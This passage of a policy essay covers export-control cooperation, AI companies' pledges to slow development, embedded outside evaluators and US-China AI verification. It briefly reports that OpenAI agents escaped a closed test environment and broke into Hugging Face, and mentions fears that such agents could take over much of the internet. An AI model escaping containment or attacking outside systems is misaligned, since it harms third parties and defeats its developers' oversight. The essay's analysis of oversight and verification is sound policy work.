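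The criminal penalties were small. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case", prosecutors could charge them only over later sales of parts and software, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had passed. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company.

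The commercial penalties were much larger. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in sales. The two illegal contracts were worth $28.1 million in total. If the lost sales would have had the same profit margin, the company could still have expected to gain from cheating as long as it put its chance of being caught below about 28 per cent. The United States later imposed a three-year ban on government purchases from Toshiba, Kongsberg and the two subsidiaries involved, under an order reproduced by CustomsMobile.

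The Reagan administration had opposed making sanctions compulsory. State Department papers released by the CIA argue that such sanctions would reduce allied support for stronger controls. That was a reasonable worry, but Japan had ignored private warnings for a year, and it tightened its law only as Congress was threatening to punish Toshiba. Japan raised both the maximum prison sentence and the time limit for prosecution to five years.

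Nobody knows how much the sales helped the Soviet navy. Estimates of the cost to the United States ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials disagreed about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before the machines arrived. Other suppliers may have contributed. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

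### The no-undercut rules

COCOM closed in March 1994. Today's export-control groups cannot block a member's sale. They depend instead on denial notices, in which a government that refuses an export licence tells the other members what it refused and who wanted to buy it, so that their officials can recognise the same buyer when it applies to them.

The Australia Group, which covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, has the clearest rule. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) allow a member to license an export "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused only after consulting that member. Equipment counts as essentially identical if it has similar specifications and the same recipient. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) describes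 a similar rule, adopted in 1992, for equipment with both nuclear and other uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor for conventional arms and related technology, requires less. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) allow a member to report such a sale after making it.

| | Australia Group | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Chemical and biological items | Nuclear-related dual-use items | Items on the two "sensitive" lists |
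| **Before approving a refused sale** | Consult the member that refused | Consult the member that refused | No duty |
| **After approving it** | No separate duty in the guidelines | No separate duty in the group's account | Tell all members within 60 days |
| **Can another member block it?** | No | No | No |

Suppose one Wassenaar member refuses to sell a machine on 1 January and notifies the others by the deadline, 2 March. If another member approves the same sale on 10 March, it does not have to report the approval until 9 May, when the machine could already be in use. In the Australia Group, the first government would have had a chance to object before the machine left the factory.

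Denial notices make it hard for a government to claim later that it sold something in ignorance, but they have large gaps as verification. They cover only refusals, so a sale that undercuts one comes to light only if the seller reports it or someone finds out by other means. A company that expects a refusal may never apply, which leaves no refusal to report. The Australia Group's rule also excludes refusals under "catch-all" laws, which cover unlisted goods that may be meant for weapons. Notices would not have exposed Toshiba Machine either, because it lied about what it was selling.

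Competitors can also use a denial notice to find a customer. The Wassenaar Arrangement treats the information its members exchange as privileged diplomatic communication, no doubt partly for this reason. Secrecy makes governments more willing to share information, but it also prevents outsiders from counting how often one member has undercut another.

Even an open breach may have no consequences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. India did not accept this, but Russia shipped it reactor fuel in 2001 despite objections from nearly all the other members, and remained in the group. When the United States planned its own nuclear trade with India, it persuaded the whole group to approve an exception in 2008, which also let other suppliers sell to India on the same terms.

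### Chips and chip-making tools

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. It could not easily do this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, because decisions there need consensus and Russia is a member. But if the United States acted alone, Chinese factories might replace American tools with those of Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The Dutch government had kept these machines from China since 2019 under American pressure.

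Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States in January 2023 to add their own controls, though the three governments never published the terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch did so for some older lithography machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules. The United States kept asking for more, including limits on repairing machines that Chinese factories already had.

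In April 2023, while China was investigating the American memory maker Micron, the *Financial Times* reported that the White House had asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from replacing any sales that Micron lost. China barred Micron's products from critical infrastructure in May. The South Korean government said it would leave the decision to the companies. Both companies had to consider their factories in China, which needed American permission to import tools.

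The United States could therefore press its allies in a way that members of the Australia Group cannot. It also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. When it extended that claim to more chip-making tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls. The same rules restricted exports of the fast memory used in AI processors, including memory made by the two Korean companies.

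It is hard to tell how well the allies have kept to these arrangements. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in October 2025 that the five largest toolmakers had sold China about $38 billion of equipment in 2024, far more than in 2022. It also found that Japanese and Dutch companies had supplied some Chinese factories that American companies could not supply. The total is weak evidence of undercutting, because most of the sales were legal, three of the five toolmakers are American, and Chinese companies were buying early in case the rules became stricter.

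Deception also remains a problem. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC of Taiwan, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC traced the design to Sophgo, another Chinese customer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. As in the Toshiba case, the discovery came after the buyer had received the goods.

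The United States then loosened its own controls. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American limits, but reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. Rules issued in January 2026 required each shipment's chips to be independently tested in the United States and capped sales of each chip to China at half the number sold to American customers.

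Supporters of the sales argued that Nvidia's newest chips were still off limits and that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it improve. Critics replied that computing power was China's main shortage in AI and that the H200 was better than anything Huawei could make in quantity. Either way, the decision changed who bore the cost of restraint. Selling China chips while withholding the tools to make them makes sense if the aim is to keep it dependent on American chips, but Nvidia and the US Treasury then collect the revenue while ASML and Tokyo Electron give up sales. This gives the United States a separate advantage, even if the policy is coherent. South Korea fares better because its companies make much of the memory in Nvidia's processors.

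Washington did not need its allies' consent, although it had needed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consent for trade with India. The immediate gain was smaller than it might have been because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and then the H200. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands is known to have relaxed its controls on tools in response. They may have kept those controls for their own security reasons, but they also had reason to fear American retaliation.

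In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Such an agreement would not necessarily stop any of the nine from selling what another has refused to sell. To prevent that, they would need a rule like the Australia Group's, which would require the United States to consult the others before approving such a sale.

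## AI companies' pledges to slow down together

Governments can bind themselves to joint restraint by treaty, but companies have less freedom because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product may break competition law. Most of the AI companies' pledges are therefore statements that a single company made and can withdraw on its own. Some apply whatever rivals do, while others take effect only if rivals hold back too. In autumn 2026, two companies began letting outsiders in to check on them.

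### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

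Few self-denial pledges go as far as the one in OpenAI's charter, which would have required OpenAI to stop competing with a leading rival and help it instead. But only OpenAI could decide whether a rival was close enough to building AGI, or careful enough, to qualify. The charter set no penalty for breaking the pledge, which required nothing of OpenAI as long as it believed it was ahead.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. The new principles it issued in April 2026 left out the promise to stand aside (Euronews, 2026), although the charter was still on its website in June. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written earlier in April that AGI had a "ring of power" to it, and that the solution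 was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI giving its full support to one project.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to put more emphasis on safety, and by 2026 some commentators thought it was in the lead. OpenAI has given no sign that it will stop competing with Anthropic.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which matched dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety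 procedures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when development outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic confirmed the change, according to Firstpost. The new version separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself, which includes publishing reports on the risks of its models. Under an appendix on competitors, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

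Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. It also cited the lack of effective regulation. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A developer that slows down alone is in the same position as the party in a prisoner's dilemma that keeps its pledge while the other breaks it.

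Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied up because he knew he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens, and a pledge to pause is likewise useful only if it holds when the company would rather continue. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable.

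People still disagree about how firm the old promise to delay was. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant conceded that an early essay on such policies mentioned escape clauses. But the essay also said "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and he thought it would be odd to read this as applying only if others delayed too.

Anthropic had already changed one of its commitments. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth safety level, including its warning tests, by the time the company reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a third-level model without doing all of this. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the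 fourth level, though not the detailed warning tests. A company that can revise its pledge at any time has little need for an exception clause. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

### If the others do the same

In June 2026 Anthropic said it wanted the world to be able to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. Lawfare quotes a conditional pledge from Anthropic, which expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier (those with the most advanced models) "also did so in a verifiable manner".

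A company that pledges to slow down only if others do avoids being the only one to stop, but each company may end up waiting for the others. Suppose that five companies would pause only together, and that in any given month each has a 90 per cent chance of being willing and able to prove that it has stopped. If these chances are independent, all five will be ready in the same month only 59 per cent of the time. If each company's chance is 60 per cent, the figure falls to 8 per cent.

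In July, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the end of the month, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief scientists, co-founders and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

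The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not themselves promise to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting individual models. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own.

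Critics said that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Each company could stop its own work, but not its rivals'. Even so, a company gave up very little by signing, and by Fearon's argument about announcements that require little sacrifice, rivals should not have learned much from a signature about what the company would do.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

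Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law required it.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

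Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei as well, but thought that companies were unlikely to slow the research itself, though they could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about the problem that worried Amodei most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

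### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

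The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, as would an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies have no common auditor or agreed testing method. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

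None of the accord's four layers concerns speed, so a company could keep every promise in it without slowing down. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

| | Who promised | What they promised | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI charter, 2018** | OpenAI | To help a careful rival that is close to AGI | OpenAI | No set penalty |
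| **Anthropic's policy, 2023** | Anthropic | To pause if safeguards fall behind | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism |
| **"Pacing the Frontier", July 2026** | Nobody | Nothing; the signatories made a request | Nobody | None |
| **Evaluator pledges, September 2026** | Anthropic, then OpenAI | To give outsiders employee-like access | The evaluators, within agreed limits | Criticism, including from the evaluators |
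| **White House accord, September 2026** | Six companies | Four layers of control | An outside auditor for each company | No legal penalty |

### What an embedded evaluator can see

Suppose a company has promised not to train a stronger model until certain safeguards work. An evaluator with full employee-like access could start with the training plans and the company's safety rules. During training, she could test checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and read records of the model's behavior. Once employees began using the model, she could review what the monitoring software had flagged and ask engineers how they had responded. She could then compare her findings with the company's public statements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company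 was following the practices it claimed to.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

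METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. The first two limits could hide part of an incident that involved a customer or led to legal advice. The third matters more for checking a promise to slow down, because an evaluator who sees how much computing power a training run uses, but not how the model is built, may find it hard to predict how capable the model will be.

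Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who would receive more information and could publish without approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each for a limited project. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for working against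 their developers, whether any model has tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If another employee approaches the team, it must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

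This falls well short of what Altman promised in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said its assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

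Access does not guarantee that evaluators will find what matters. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and admitted that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

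Still, evaluators could make a joint slowdown much easier to keep. Suppose two companies agree not to start a large training run for six months, and one secretly starts a run that takes four months. If its rival finds out only when the new model is ready, the violator has a four-month lead. If an evaluator notices in the first week and can publish three weeks later, the rival can start its own run after one month, which cuts the lead to about a month. But this works only if both companies have evaluators who are free to look for such a run and report it. Under the published terms, METR might be able to do this at Anthropic, but nobody could at OpenAI.

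### Who pays and who chooses

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to act as an evaluator, while the nonprofits it approached would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard because it already had a joint business group with Anthropic.

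METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* counters that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Such ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR's right to dispute redactions in public gives it some protection. But a rival would want to know about the ties before trusting a report that Anthropic had kept its word. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

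Employees also have to feel free to speak. In the autumn OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make evaluators' interviews less useful.

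### Competition law

The first step of Amodei's plan raises few antitrust problems because a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with its rivals. The second step is harder because American law forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions may not protect the companies, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

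Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as testing models together. According to Lawfare, the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Even a public offer to pause if others do could look like an invitation to collude.

Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons, it's helpful for the U.S. government to mediate" such discussions. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". No court seems to have ruled on a joint AI slowdown, so nobody knows how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. The accord's regular meetings on safety standards probably carry little antitrust risk, but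 the accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law if they discuss how fast each will develop AI. Congress could remove the obstacle by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

### Do the pledges favour the leaders?

Many critics think Anthropic wants this. Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a restriction Anthropic imposes on itself becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. Townhall adds that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb but start-ups cannot. An audit programme costing $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 10 per cent at one that earns $200 million.

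A law could avoid much of this by covering only the largest developers. That would still leave companies such as Meta, which might catch up if nobody slowed them down. Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Townhall.

Il Foglio's argument is also weaker than it seems, because a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would ask for the same rules as one that wanted to hold back its rivals. Neither would want to stop alone. Telling them apart requires looking at what the company has given up. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, points out that Amodei was already arguing for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Amodei has also listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin's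 list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz sets out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that Amodei's examples were costly.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements, including compulsory evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes the announcement but is deeply cynical, noting that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The delay is a real sacrifice if rivals kept training in the meantime,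 but it is only about a tenth of the shorter period that Amodei had said would make a great difference.

Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argues that a leading company can influence the others to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that when Anthropic races to stay in the lead, it also pushes the others to race.

In September Amodei offered American companies a slowdown "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Like the 1958 American offer to halt nuclear tests, his offer is easier to believe because it would preserve the leader's position. For the same reason, Meta and xAI have less to gain from accepting it.

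## What the United States and China have promised on AI, and how it could be verified

The last step of Amodei's plan was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, most importantly China's. By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither had agreed to slow down.

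### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue, but the White House had confirmed it only informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The two presidents named the dialogue in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, under which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and open a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026) lists the other outcomes, from tariffs to coal, and none of them limits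 AI development.

The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the incident channel had no starting date. Nobody had defined which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. It is unclear, for example, whether such a channel would have obliged Washington to tell Beijing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

China's foreign ministry confirmed the AI safety channel in a one-page statement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also did not want to share much, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

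On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a slightly broader agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige anyone to withhold a model that fails a test.

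Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first promise would require a person to take part in every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, whereas under the second a general could approve an offensive and leave the rest to software.

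No official text makes clear which of these the presidents meant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but the account does not mention weapons or say that Trump agreed. The two governments were clearer in November 2024, when both published an agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

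Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military promise, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard because, even if an inspector saw that an officer has to press a button before a weapon fires, programmers could remove that step in minutes, so the breakout time is close to zero. Even an army that intends to keep the promise might drift away from it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

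This is the closest the two countries have come to a self-denial pledge on AI, since an army that waits for a person to decide gives up some speed. They are still competing in everything else. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Trump also said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but did not specify them.

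### Claims that outsiders could check

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, thinks it would be foolish to promise China more than this. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September, according to the Associated Press article *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He added that China had already rejected slowing down.

Researchers who have studied verification are more hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutes, concludes that even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need large investments. On this view, Sacks is roughly right about the present,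 because nobody has installed the equipment, but wrong to treat the problem as permanent.

On 24 November 2026, Chinese, American and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on what the two countries could do. The paper examines how governments can turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that others can check. For example, "AI stays under human control" is too vague to check, but governments could check a claim such as "No training run in this building used more than a set amount of computing."

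The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly speaking, oversight relies on people with access, such as inspectors, auditors or evaluators like METR's team at Anthropic. With proof, the developer supplies evidence, such as a cryptographic record of a training run, that a sceptic can test without trusting the developer. Infrastructure means building the checks into the chips, cables and power supplies. Each approach has a different limitation. Inspectors see only what their hosts show them, a proof covers only the run the developer chose to submit, and monitoring some chips provides no information about unmonitored ones.

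Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. In the test-ban talks, the Soviets distrusted American earthquake data, and China would have similar doubts about a sealed monitoring device designed in California. Shih and colleagues say that the verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing.

### Checking a limit on training

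Suppose the two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as additions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty with this limit. The limit is strict, since by the paper's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as many.

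The governments would start by declaring how many AI chips they had, of which types, and in which buildings. This needs laws and a register but no new technology. A declaration proves little by itself, because a government that planned to cheat would leave some chips off the list. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise argues that AI companies' reports on themselves are no substitute for outside oversight.

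Inspectors would then count the chips. They could track new ones fairly easily, because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, using ASML's machines, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could already follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production as a last resort. This assumes that China would open its own chip factories to inspectors.

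Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with search warrants and spies should find many more. They would have to be extremely thorough, though, because finding 99.9 per cent of the chips would still leave about 20,000 missing.

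A much smaller number could break the limit. Suppose each hidden chip is an Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed:

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **16** | 18 days | 5 years |
| **100** | 3 days | 9½ months |
| **1,000** | 7 hours | 1 month |
| **10,000** | 42 minutes | 3 days |

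Inspectors must also find out what the declared chips are doing. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can do about 10²⁵ operations in a month, ten times the limit. Even if its operator shows that 90 per cent of these operations were used to answer customers' questions, the other 10 per cent is enough for a forbidden training run. Inspectors of large plutonium plants have the same problem, because a discrepancy that is small relative to the plant's output can still be enough plutonium for a weapon.

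Inspectors can learn a good deal about whether chips are training a model or answering questions by measuring network traffic and power. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while a chip that is answering questions usually needs to communicate with only a few others. This difference is becoming less clear because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training time producing answers.

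Inspectors can also repeat parts of a declared training run. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used in each interval. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, redo the training and compare the results with the saved copies, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, repeating 60 of them would expose the falsification about 95 per cent of the time. But inspectors cannot use this method to find a run that the developer never declared.

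Inspectors and cameras could begin this work almost at once. Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then relying more on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips, which engineers still have to develop. If nobody can tell what a data centre is doing, inspectors can have it switched off and verify that it stays off, which would work but would deprive the owner of its use.

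The search for undeclared sites is the least mature step. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table shows that such a site could break the limit in three days, so inspectors would need to notice it during construction. A site with 1,000 chips might look like any other warehouse, and governments would depend on electricity records, informers and luck to find it. If they managed to track all new chips, they would only have to search for those made before the agreement.

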